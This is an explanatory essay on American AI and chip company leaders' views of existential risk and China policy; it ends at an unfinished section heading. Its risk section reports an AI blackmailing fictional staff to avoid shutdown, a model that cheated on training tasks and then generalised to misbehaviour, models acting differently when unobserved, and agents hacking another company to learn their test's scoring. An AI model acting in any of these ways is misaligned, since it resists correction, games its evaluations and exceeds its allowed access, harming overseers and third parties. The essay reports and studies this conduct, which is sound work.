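# What AI company leaders say about existential risk and China, and where it places them in American politics

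## Who the company leaders are and what they disagree about

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. Days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips those developers depend on, said in an interview that there was zero chance of the world ending in 2030 and that existing law was enough to govern AI (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). They also disagree about China. Huang objects to American bans on selling technology there, while Amodei wants the US government to keep China from getting the most advanced chips.

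The leaders of the top American AI and chip companies disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and about how the United States should deal with China. These questions are logically separate, since someone could fear AI and still favour trade with China, or think that fear is silly and favour a blockade. In practice, the race argument connects them. This is the claim that the United States must not slow or regulate AI because China would then take the lead.

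Amodei and Huang are also closer than their September remarks suggest. Amodei asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, and he has said explicitly that this does not mean stopping, The Indian Express reported. According to the same newspaper, Huang thinks a company should slow down if it believes its own systems are becoming uncontrollable. He does not extend this to the rest of the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* reports that he wants the industry to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", while never shipping an unsafe product. Both men accept that a developer may have reason to slow down, but they disagree about how likely the worst outcome is and whether one company's caution should bind its rivals.

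### The people and their companies

| Leader | Post in December 2026 | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive, Anthropic | The Claude models, largely to businesses |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | ChatGPT, coding tools and models for other companies to build on |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | As above |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair, Google DeepMind; chief scientist, Alphabet (Google's parent) | Advertising, cloud computing and the Gemini models |
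| Elon Musk | Chief executive, SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026 | Rocket launches, satellite internet and the Grok models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram; Meta also builds the Muse models |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Office software and cloud computing |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models | The Copilot assistant |
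| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive, Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | A venture capital firm: it invests in start-ups, many of them in AI |

Some of these posts are recent. Hassabis led DeepMind until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its operations, including the development of Gemini, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman took charge of the ChatGPT business in July. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later, according to Mint's *Who will replace Jensen Huang?* (2026). Unlike the others, Andreessen runs no laboratory, but he matters here as a leading figure of the tech right, the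 technology investors and executives who have allied themselves with the Republican Party and want AI built fast with few rules.

Most of these people have known one another for years. Altman, Brockman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman, fundadores y creadores de ChatGPT* (2026). Amodei ran research there and helped lead work on two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, before co-founding Anthropic, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now competes with it.

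Google also plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which competes directly with its Gemini models (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of some 120,000 companies that use tools from one or both. Anthropic received three-quarters of what these companies spent on the two at the start of 2026, but by September the split was roughly even. Altman endorsed Amodei's call for pacing that month, when OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic, its closest rival, by this measure. Huang opposed a slowdown among companies that are his own customers.

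### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is wider and also includes mass death or civilisation-scale damage that humanity would survive. A pandemic designed with AI's help that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. A leader who accepts that AI poses a catastrophic risk therefore does not necessarily accept that it poses an existential one, but speakers often conflate the two. For example, the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), groups them as "catastrophic or existential risks".

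Much of the existential worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration also uses the word for AI in general, which causes some confusion. Most proposals for rules concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so the category changes as models improve. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would use it for spam and propaganda, but GPT-2 is very weak by 2026 standards.

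Developers train a model by having a computer process huge quantities of text, code and images and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions are good. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and then to run it for users. Other things being equal, more compute makes a model more capable, and may also make it more worrying. Eric Xu, the rotating chairperson of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may not perceive the dangers that American firms report because they lack the same "massive computing power", according to a Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE.

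Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, here AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. Chips are the target because a government that wants to hold back another country's AI has few other things it can restrict. Researchers publish many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of them, so smuggling in a few is not enough, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia is subject to American law, and American rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so one licensing office can affect most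 of the world's supply.

That office can also set the limit higher or lower. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, but CBS News reported that the government still barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Wherever the limit is set, smugglers can get around it by routing chips through third countries, and Chinese companies can rent compute in data centres abroad.

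AI abilities can also spread without chip sales. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it afterwards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send in questions. A competitor can still copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers to a very large number of questions. Distillation takes some compute, but far less than the original developer used. This is why people who argue about chip sales tend to end up arguing about published models as well.

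### How to tell what a leader thinks

Evidence about a leader's position comes from public statements, formal requests to government, spending, and the company's conduct. These differ in what the leader gives up or risks by providing them.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to produce, and they need close reading. Huang's zero is about 2030, so someone very worried about 2040 could agree with it. The occasion matters too. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, that called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported. The next day, at an Amazon conference, Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according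 to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because someone can forecast a thing and want limits on it, but a reader who saw only one of them would misunderstand Altman's position.

What leaders say also changes over time. In mid-2023 Nadella was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human thinking (Pillay, 2025, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). In September 2026 he insisted that advanced AI must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He may have changed his mind, or the question may have changed. Other statements are conditional. Suleyman says in Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* that he would call for everyone to stop developing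 AI if consciousness began to emerge in training. He also says he has seen no evidence of conscious AI, so the promise doesn't yet require him to do anything.

A company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits, so the lawyers who draft its prospectus have reason to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning that its safeguards might prove inadequate may therefore reflect what the company believes, or only its lawyers' caution.

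Formal requests to government include testimony, written comments on proposed rules, licence applications and lobbying for a particular bill. They are more specific than interviews, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime. A general complaint about government doesn't count as a request. For example, Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. OpenAI has gone further and called for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Indian Express. The motive for such a request is hard to judge from the request alone, because a developer that feared its own technology would want rules for everyone, and so would a large developer that expected the paperwork to put smaller ones out of business. David Sacks,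 formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accuses Anthropic of the second motive. It helps to ask whether the proposed rule would burden the company that wants it.

Donations are harder to fake than statements, but they can also be ambiguous. Brockman and his wife planned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that works to elect pro-AI candidates to Congress, but then cancelled it. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) The money was their own, not OpenAI's. According to The Wall Street Journal, Brockman explained that he believes safety and innovation go together and that people had come, "rightly or wrongly", to see the group as opposed to that idea. The cancellation shows that the donation had become a liability for OpenAI, but not that he now disagrees with the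 group's aims.

Conduct means what a company builds, sells, delays or refuses to do. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluating its most capable models for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Meta delayed a Muse product over safety concerns while Zuckerberg argued against an industry-wide slowdown, so his conduct was more cautious than his politics. But conduct is evidence of belief only when the company had a choice. The law forbids Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the fact that it doesn't sell them there isn't evidence that Huang opposes such sales.

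These kinds of evidence can conflict for several reasons, including hypocrisy. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Pillay that there is often a gap between the idealism of public statements and the "hard-nosed business logic" behind decisions. Competition can produce that gap even in a sincere chief executive, who may believe the whole industry is moving too fast but still move fast because slowing down alone would give the lead to someone less careful. Amodei made a version of this argument in 2025, saying that building too fast risks losing control of AI and building too slowly risks letting authoritarian countries win. Musk backed a call for a six-month halt in 2023 and founded xAI the same year. He may never have meant to support a halt, or he may have concluded that none was coming and that he would rather compete than stay out.

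A company's decisions also may not reflect its leader's views. NPR explains that an oversight body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and that the co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a public listing might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. If Anthropic releases a model that Amodei's essays seem to rule out, the release will be weaker evidence about him than about the people he answers to.

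As a working rule, an act that required a leader to give something up counts for more than a remark that didn't, provided the leader was free to do otherwise.

### Agreeing with a coalition and belonging to one

The Indian Express described quite different complaints among the people resisting an AI slowdown in September 2026. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and treated AI as a contest with China. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supported independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but opposed restrictions that would give the established laboratories control over everyone else. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, attacked the safety movement's philosophy, which in his view lets a small group that claims special knowledge restrict the rest of society. All three might oppose a bill that let the largest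 developers set the industry's pace. If the bill instead required outside testing of those developers and protected open-weight models, Dorsey could plausibly support it.

Belonging to a political coalition takes more than agreeing with it on an issue. Members do things for one another, such as paying for campaigns or supporting a partner's cause in exchange for help with their own, and they keep doing so when the issue changes. Huang agrees with Trump that AI needs no new rules, and they are on good enough terms that when Trump phoned him in the middle of a technology conference, Huang put him on speakerphone for the audience. But this access and agreement don't by themselves make Huang a member of Trump's coalition, and Trump's government keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China against Huang's wishes.

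People who want more done about safety also disagree about the danger and the remedy. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, dismissed much of the doomsday talk but still wanted Congress to pass AI safety standards by the end of 2026, according to TimesLIVE. David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, thinks AI could kill everyone, considers regulation insufficient and wants an indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development. Amodei shares Warner's support for safety testing and Krueger's concern about the danger. But Krueger's moratorium would halt Anthropic's main work, and Warner could vote for safety standards without believing Amodei's warnings about extinction.

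## What company leaders believe about existential risk

A leader's position on existential risk covers how likely a disaster is, how soon it could come, how it could happen, and what people should do about it. Two leaders can agree on one of these and disagree on the rest. The usual scenarios are loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended; weapons, especially engineered diseases; and concentrated power, where a government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else.

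Musk and Amodei give similar odds of an existential catastrophe from AI but have responded to the risk differently. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) put Musk's estimate at up to 20% and Amodei's at 25%. After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well and that, if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, spent that year supporting state laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures.

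Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also called AI an existential risk. According to Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, Schmidt meant that AI could harm or kill a great many people, and he worries more about misuse than about losing control of AI. Harm on that scale would be catastrophic, but not necessarily existential. Lovely also cites several sources who claim that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, thinks AI could kill everyone but regards superintelligence as just the next step in evolution. If they are right, Page could accept Amodei's estimate of the odds and still see no reason to prevent that outcome.

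### How the leaders' views have changed

In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. People often mistakenly quote this as his probability of human extinction. His full answer, which Lovely reproduces, adds together failures of the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflicts that AI provokes between them, and ways in which society can't cope. Humanity might survive some of these, so the figure is an upper limit on his estimate of existential risk at the time, and his actual estimate could be well below it.

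In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios reported that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, with no chance of an outcome in between, so he probably meant them as rough figures.

Amodei's estimate of the risk has hardly changed, but his views on timing and remedies have. In November 2024 he said that slowing down was the last thing anyone should want. In January 2026 he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and running in millions of copies. He still thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully, and he wanted to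 begin with disclosure laws. In June he proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and said the most powerful systems might become a threat to humanity itself "perhaps relatively soon". By September he was calling for AI development to be paced.

Amodei lists several routes to disaster, including AI systems that act on their own goals, terrorist attacks, and a state or company that uses AI to seize power. Of the kinds of misuse, he worries most about biology. He argues in the January essay that the few people who could release a plague today tend to have careers and stable lives, so they have little desire to do it. An AI that could guide anyone through the steps would give the same ability to people who want to use it.

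In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. That seems right, but it makes his own 25% estimate hard to interpret, since it must include a guess about how well developers and governments will behave.

Altman's tone has changed more than Amodei's. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May he told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that the technology could do significant harm to the world, and he proposed an agency to license the most capable models.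 Lovely points out that he didn't mention extinction when the senators asked about his fears. In November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only risk he named was to jobs. In May 2025 he told the Senate commerce committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. He endorsed pacing in September 2026 and limits on superintelligence that November.

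Some of Altman's apparently conflicting statements are consistent if he is relaxed about some models and afraid of later ones. In 2023 he said that existing models weren't dangerous and that future ones might need rules. In December 2024 he said that many of the safety concerns belong to superintelligence, which he expected to come long after AI first matched human thinking. But his June 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which may have been a joke, contradicts what he said in November 2023 whichever models he had in mind. He also went from supporting licensing to opposing prior approval within two years.

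Musk's main fear is loss of control. At a dinner in the mid-2010s he told Zuckerberg and several of Facebook's researchers that AI was improving so quickly that it could become dangerous before anyone noticed. The journalist Cade Metz, whose account Lovely quotes, writes that nobody there could quite tell whether Musk believed this or was posturing.

Hassabis refuses to put a number on the risk. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said that it was above zero and probably not negligible, but that any figure would imply a precision nobody has. He also gave AI about an even chance of matching human thinking by 2030. Suleyman hasn't given a number either. According to TimesLIVE, he thinks that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be harder than anything people have faced, and may be impossible if the system believes it is conscious and has rights. He therefore wants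 developers to remove speculation about consciousness from their training documents.

Zuckerberg has been a sceptic for a decade. In 2016, when asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing he or others would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. That statement does not cover the models of 2026. In September 2026 he said that competition and liability give each laboratory enough reason to train its models safely.

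Huang gave his 0% figure for 2030 in response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and who had warned earlier that month that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But Huang also rejects the risk altogether. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030* reports that he denied any extinction risk from AI, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* quotes him in July 2026 calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense", without giving a date. He has occasionally been less definite. TechSpot reports that he declined to answer directly when an interviewer asked about Musk's 20% figure.

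Huang's confidence also depends on human oversight. In 2023 he imagined an AI that learns by itself and starts making its own decisions, and said that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, and that models might build their successors without human help within one or two years. If Amodei is right, developers will soon have to decide whether to follow Huang's rule.

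| Leader | How likely | How soon | By what route | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe (2023); 25% for "really, really badly" (2025) | Powerful AI possibly in 1–2 years (January 2026) | Loss of control, weapons, seizure of power | Mandatory testing (June 2026); pacing (September 2026) |
| Altman | "Probably the greatest threat" to humanity (2015); doesn't expect extinction (2023) | With superintelligence, not before (2024) | Superhuman AI (2015); very unequal power (2024) | Licensing (2023); no prior approval (2025); pacing (2026) |
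| Hassabis | Above zero, no figure (2025) | Even chance of human-level AI by 2030 (2025) | Misuse and loss of control | Broadly Amodei's plan, with details to settle (2026) |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Possibly before anyone notices (mid-2010s) | Loss of control | Six-month pause (2023); pacing (2026) |
| Suleyman | No figure | No date | Loss of control, especially of AI that thinks it is conscious (2026) | No talk of consciousness in training documents (2026) |
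| Zuckerberg | Fear is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Not from the next year's work (2024) | Only if developers "really mess something up" (2016) | Each laboratory sets its own pace (2026) |
| Huang | Zero (2026) | Never | None that he accepts | Existing law (2026); a human in the loop (2023) |

### Who signed the open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang did not sign it. In October 2025 the Future of Life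 Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed, but none of the heads of the leading American laboratories did.

Most heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction sentence, which contains no policy. A signatory could go on to support a ban, a licensing agency or no new rules at all, so Altman broke no promise when he told the Senate two years later that prior approval would be disastrous. The pause letter, which Musk signed, did call for a specific action, but nobody could enforce it, even against signatories.

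A missing signature is also weak evidence of what a leader believes. Musk didn't sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, although he gives higher odds of disaster than most people in the industry would admit to. Someone who fears superintelligence might also refuse to support a ban because they think its conditions are unworkable.

The replies to Amodei's September 2026 essay were similar. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk's reply was three words long. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This commits him to more than the 2023 sentence did, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there.

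### The case against existential risk

Sceptics argue that nobody has shown how AI would come to threaten humanity. Huang told the journalist Stephen Witt in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work, because it only processes data. Andreessen says AI is just maths, according to Fortune (2024). Sceptics can apply this argument even to powerful AI. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but wants nothing, so on this view anyone who predicts that a more general machine will want power needs to explain why it would.

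The standard argument for disaster is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that developers train on many different tasks will learn to seek power and will carry the habit into the real world. Amodei doesn't accept this as proof. In the January essay he says its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for evidence. The argument also assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal consistently, while Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a large range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Sceptics can point out that these objections come from someone who takes the danger more seriously than most of his peers.

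Describing AI as maths does little to settle whether it is dangerous. A human brain can also be described as cells adding up signals, and people can do great harm. Amodei relies on a weaker claim than the traditional argument for AI risk. He argues that training produces behaviour developers didn't ask for, and that some of it will be both persistent and destructive. A very capable system that behaved this way could be dangerous even if nobody had predicted exactly how.

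He has some experimental evidence. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the tasks.

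Critics say such experiments entrap the model by inviting bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may accidentally invite the same behaviour, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. I don't think the critics have a good answer to the second point. But the experiments don't show how often unwanted motives would survive in a finished model, or whether those motives could ever lead it to take control from humans.

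Some leaders also argue that engineers will keep AI under control as they have other machines. Zuckerberg compared people who worried about AI in 2016 to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said people built planes first and made them safe afterwards, and would never have built one if they had put safety first. Engineers learned what makes aircraft fail by flying them, and could not have worked it out beforehand. Altman made a political version of the argument in 2024, saying that people already live with institutions far more capable than any individual, and know how to handle them as long as nobody has vastly more power than everyone else.

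The comparison with aircraft works only if people survive the early failures. Investigators can study a crashed plane and change the next one, but nobody could correct the mistake after permanently losing control of AI. Amodei accepts aviation as a model for now and bases his proposed rules on the American aviation regulator, but he thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material instead. He also doubts that testing will catch every fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some safety tests. When researchers altered another model internally to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Amodei points out that a balance of power among many AI systems could also break down, because companies train them in similar ways and they might all fail together.

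Sceptics also say the alarm does harm. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang calls the predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. Ma (2026) reports that Huang thinks the people who warn of an apocalypse mean well but that their predictions will backfire. Zuckerberg's examples in 2016 were self-driving cars that prevent accidents and systems that help doctors diagnose disease. If fear delays these, people die who would otherwise have lived. Huang also told CBS News that the doomsday narrative shouldn't exempt anyone from existing liability laws.

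Amodei agrees with part of this. He thinks some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 sounded religious, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and made a backlash inevitable. The harm caused by alarm is a reason to describe a risk carefully, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. Any delay is a waste if the chance of disaster is zero, but even a chance of a few per cent may justify some delay. So this argument depends on the sceptics being right about mechanism or control.

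### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and learned of this only after the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic has disclosed less severe incidents of its own.

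The attack suggests where a dangerous motive could come from. OpenAI had given the agents a task with a score, and according to METR, they attacked another company to learn about the score. They didn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. The attack also weakens the argument from engineering control, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and OpenAI's staff failed to notice that they weren't. Huang's rule that a company should never ship an unsafe product wouldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test and didn't depend on OpenAI shipping anything.

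On the other hand, trying to understand a scoring system is very different from trying to take over the world. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so they went beyond the limits of their task but didn't invent a new one. The attack also doesn't show that agents could keep control of computers while people tried to remove them, which they would have to do to threaten humanity.

Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the safety problems are real whether such hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from negligence. But the cause matters to the argument between Huang and Amodei. If it was negligence, better isolation and monitoring might fix the problem, as Huang would expect. Companies would have to get this right every time, though, with more capable agents and while competing with one another. OpenAI failed to in July, despite having strong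 reasons to get it right.

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such botnets would show that agents can keep control of computers against the owners' wishes, which the Hugging Face attack did not show. They would not by themselves prove that AI poses an existential risk, because humanity would survive the damage.

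## What company leaders want from China policy

AI company leaders face at least four separate questions about China: whether American firms should sell it AI chips, whether Chinese firms should be able to use American models, whether to do other business there, and whether Washington should negotiate limits on AI with Beijing. They therefore don't fit well into Washington's categories of China hawks, who put limiting China's power ahead of trade with it, and doves, who prefer trade and negotiation.

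An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A carmaker's chief executive could run a factory in Shanghai and still think Nvidia should sell nothing in China. A government can also withhold technology from a rival while negotiating with it. During the Cold War, the United States restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union while signing arms-control treaties with it.

### Selling chips

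Amodei and Huang disagree most about chips. Amodei opposed selling them to China long before he called for pacing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of leading American models at lower cost, which made some people doubt that chip controls were working. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important". A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit, the news site Observer reported. In his September 2026 essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

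Nvidia's Huang wants to sell chips to China, and Observer partly credits his lobbying for the Trump administration's looser export rules. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Nvidia has generally favoured "some" exports, partly so that developers in China build on American technology.

Like Amodei, OpenAI supported strict chip controls on China in March 2025. In response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, asked the government to keep the controls and suggested ways to widen them.

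### Letting Chinese companies use American models

Anthropic has gone furthest in turning Chinese customers away. Its terms of service already prohibited the use of Claude in China, but according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Chinese companies kept getting access in other ways, such as through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent, for example, lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

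Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even if their leaders would rather not, and that the companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

OpenAI had already limited sales to China when Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled firms, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first such limit by an American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) explained that Anthropic's rule was new because it was based on ownership, and added that it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. Three months later, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that it was still the only frontier company with such a rule. Anthropic gave up paying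 customers by adopting it, which is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about China.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. It has never offered ChatGPT in China, and people there use it through virtual private networks, which disguise their location, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted. But OpenAI couldn't have launched it there without government approval. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that most new AI models for the public in China must pass a series of government tests before release, including tests for political content. OpenAI had more of a choice about software developers, who had been connecting directly to its models from China. In June 2024 it told them it would start blocking this traffic on 9 July.

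After the block, some Chinese companies could still buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time. Microsoft sold access through its Azure cloud service, and it said that summer that eligible customers in China could keep using the models from data centres elsewhere.

Chinese companies can't be barred from using an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. Huang promoted a letter supporting these models in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had argued in an essay that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because its spies could steal them, and would mainly deprive everyone else. Both men supported a way of releasing models that gives Chinese companies access, though neither was asking for them to have it.

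### Doing business in China

Musk has the most to lose in China. His car company, Tesla, opened a factory in Shanghai at the end of 2019. Tesla was the first foreign carmaker that Beijing allowed to own its Chinese plant outright, and Chinese state-owned banks lent it money for construction. In 2024 the factory produced about half of the cars Tesla delivered worldwide, and about a fifth of Tesla's revenue came from China, according to its annual report. A hostile Chinese government could hurt Musk's business far more than Amodei's, which has already given up its Chinese customers.

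Microsoft has been in China longer but depends on it less. It opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, which trained many of the people who went on to lead Chinese AI companies. A Chinese firm, 21Vianet, has run a separate mainland version of Azure since 2014. The laboratory may matter more to Nadella than sales in China do. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that China supplied only about 1.5% of the company's revenue.

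Zuckerberg spent years trying to get Facebook into China, where the government had blocked it in 2009. In 2014 he answered questions in Mandarin at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2016 he posted a photograph of himself jogging through Tiananmen Square in heavy smog. Later that year, The New York Times reported that Facebook had built software that could keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places, which would have let a Chinese partner censor them. Facebook doesn't seem to have used it. In a 2019 speech at Georgetown University, Zuckerberg said that he had worked hard to bring Facebook to China, but that the two sides could never agree on terms.

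Meta does not operate its networks in China, but it still makes money from Chinese companies that buy advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers in other countries. This revenue was about $18 billion in 2024, or 11% of the total, according to its annual report. Beijing decided to keep Meta's networks out, so their absence is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's views. His attempts to enter the market are better evidence, but they concerned a social network, and he made them well before AI became a national security issue.

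Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reported that Huang and several other business leaders joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Restrictions on advanced chips were a likely point of dispute at the talks.

### Negotiating limits with Beijing

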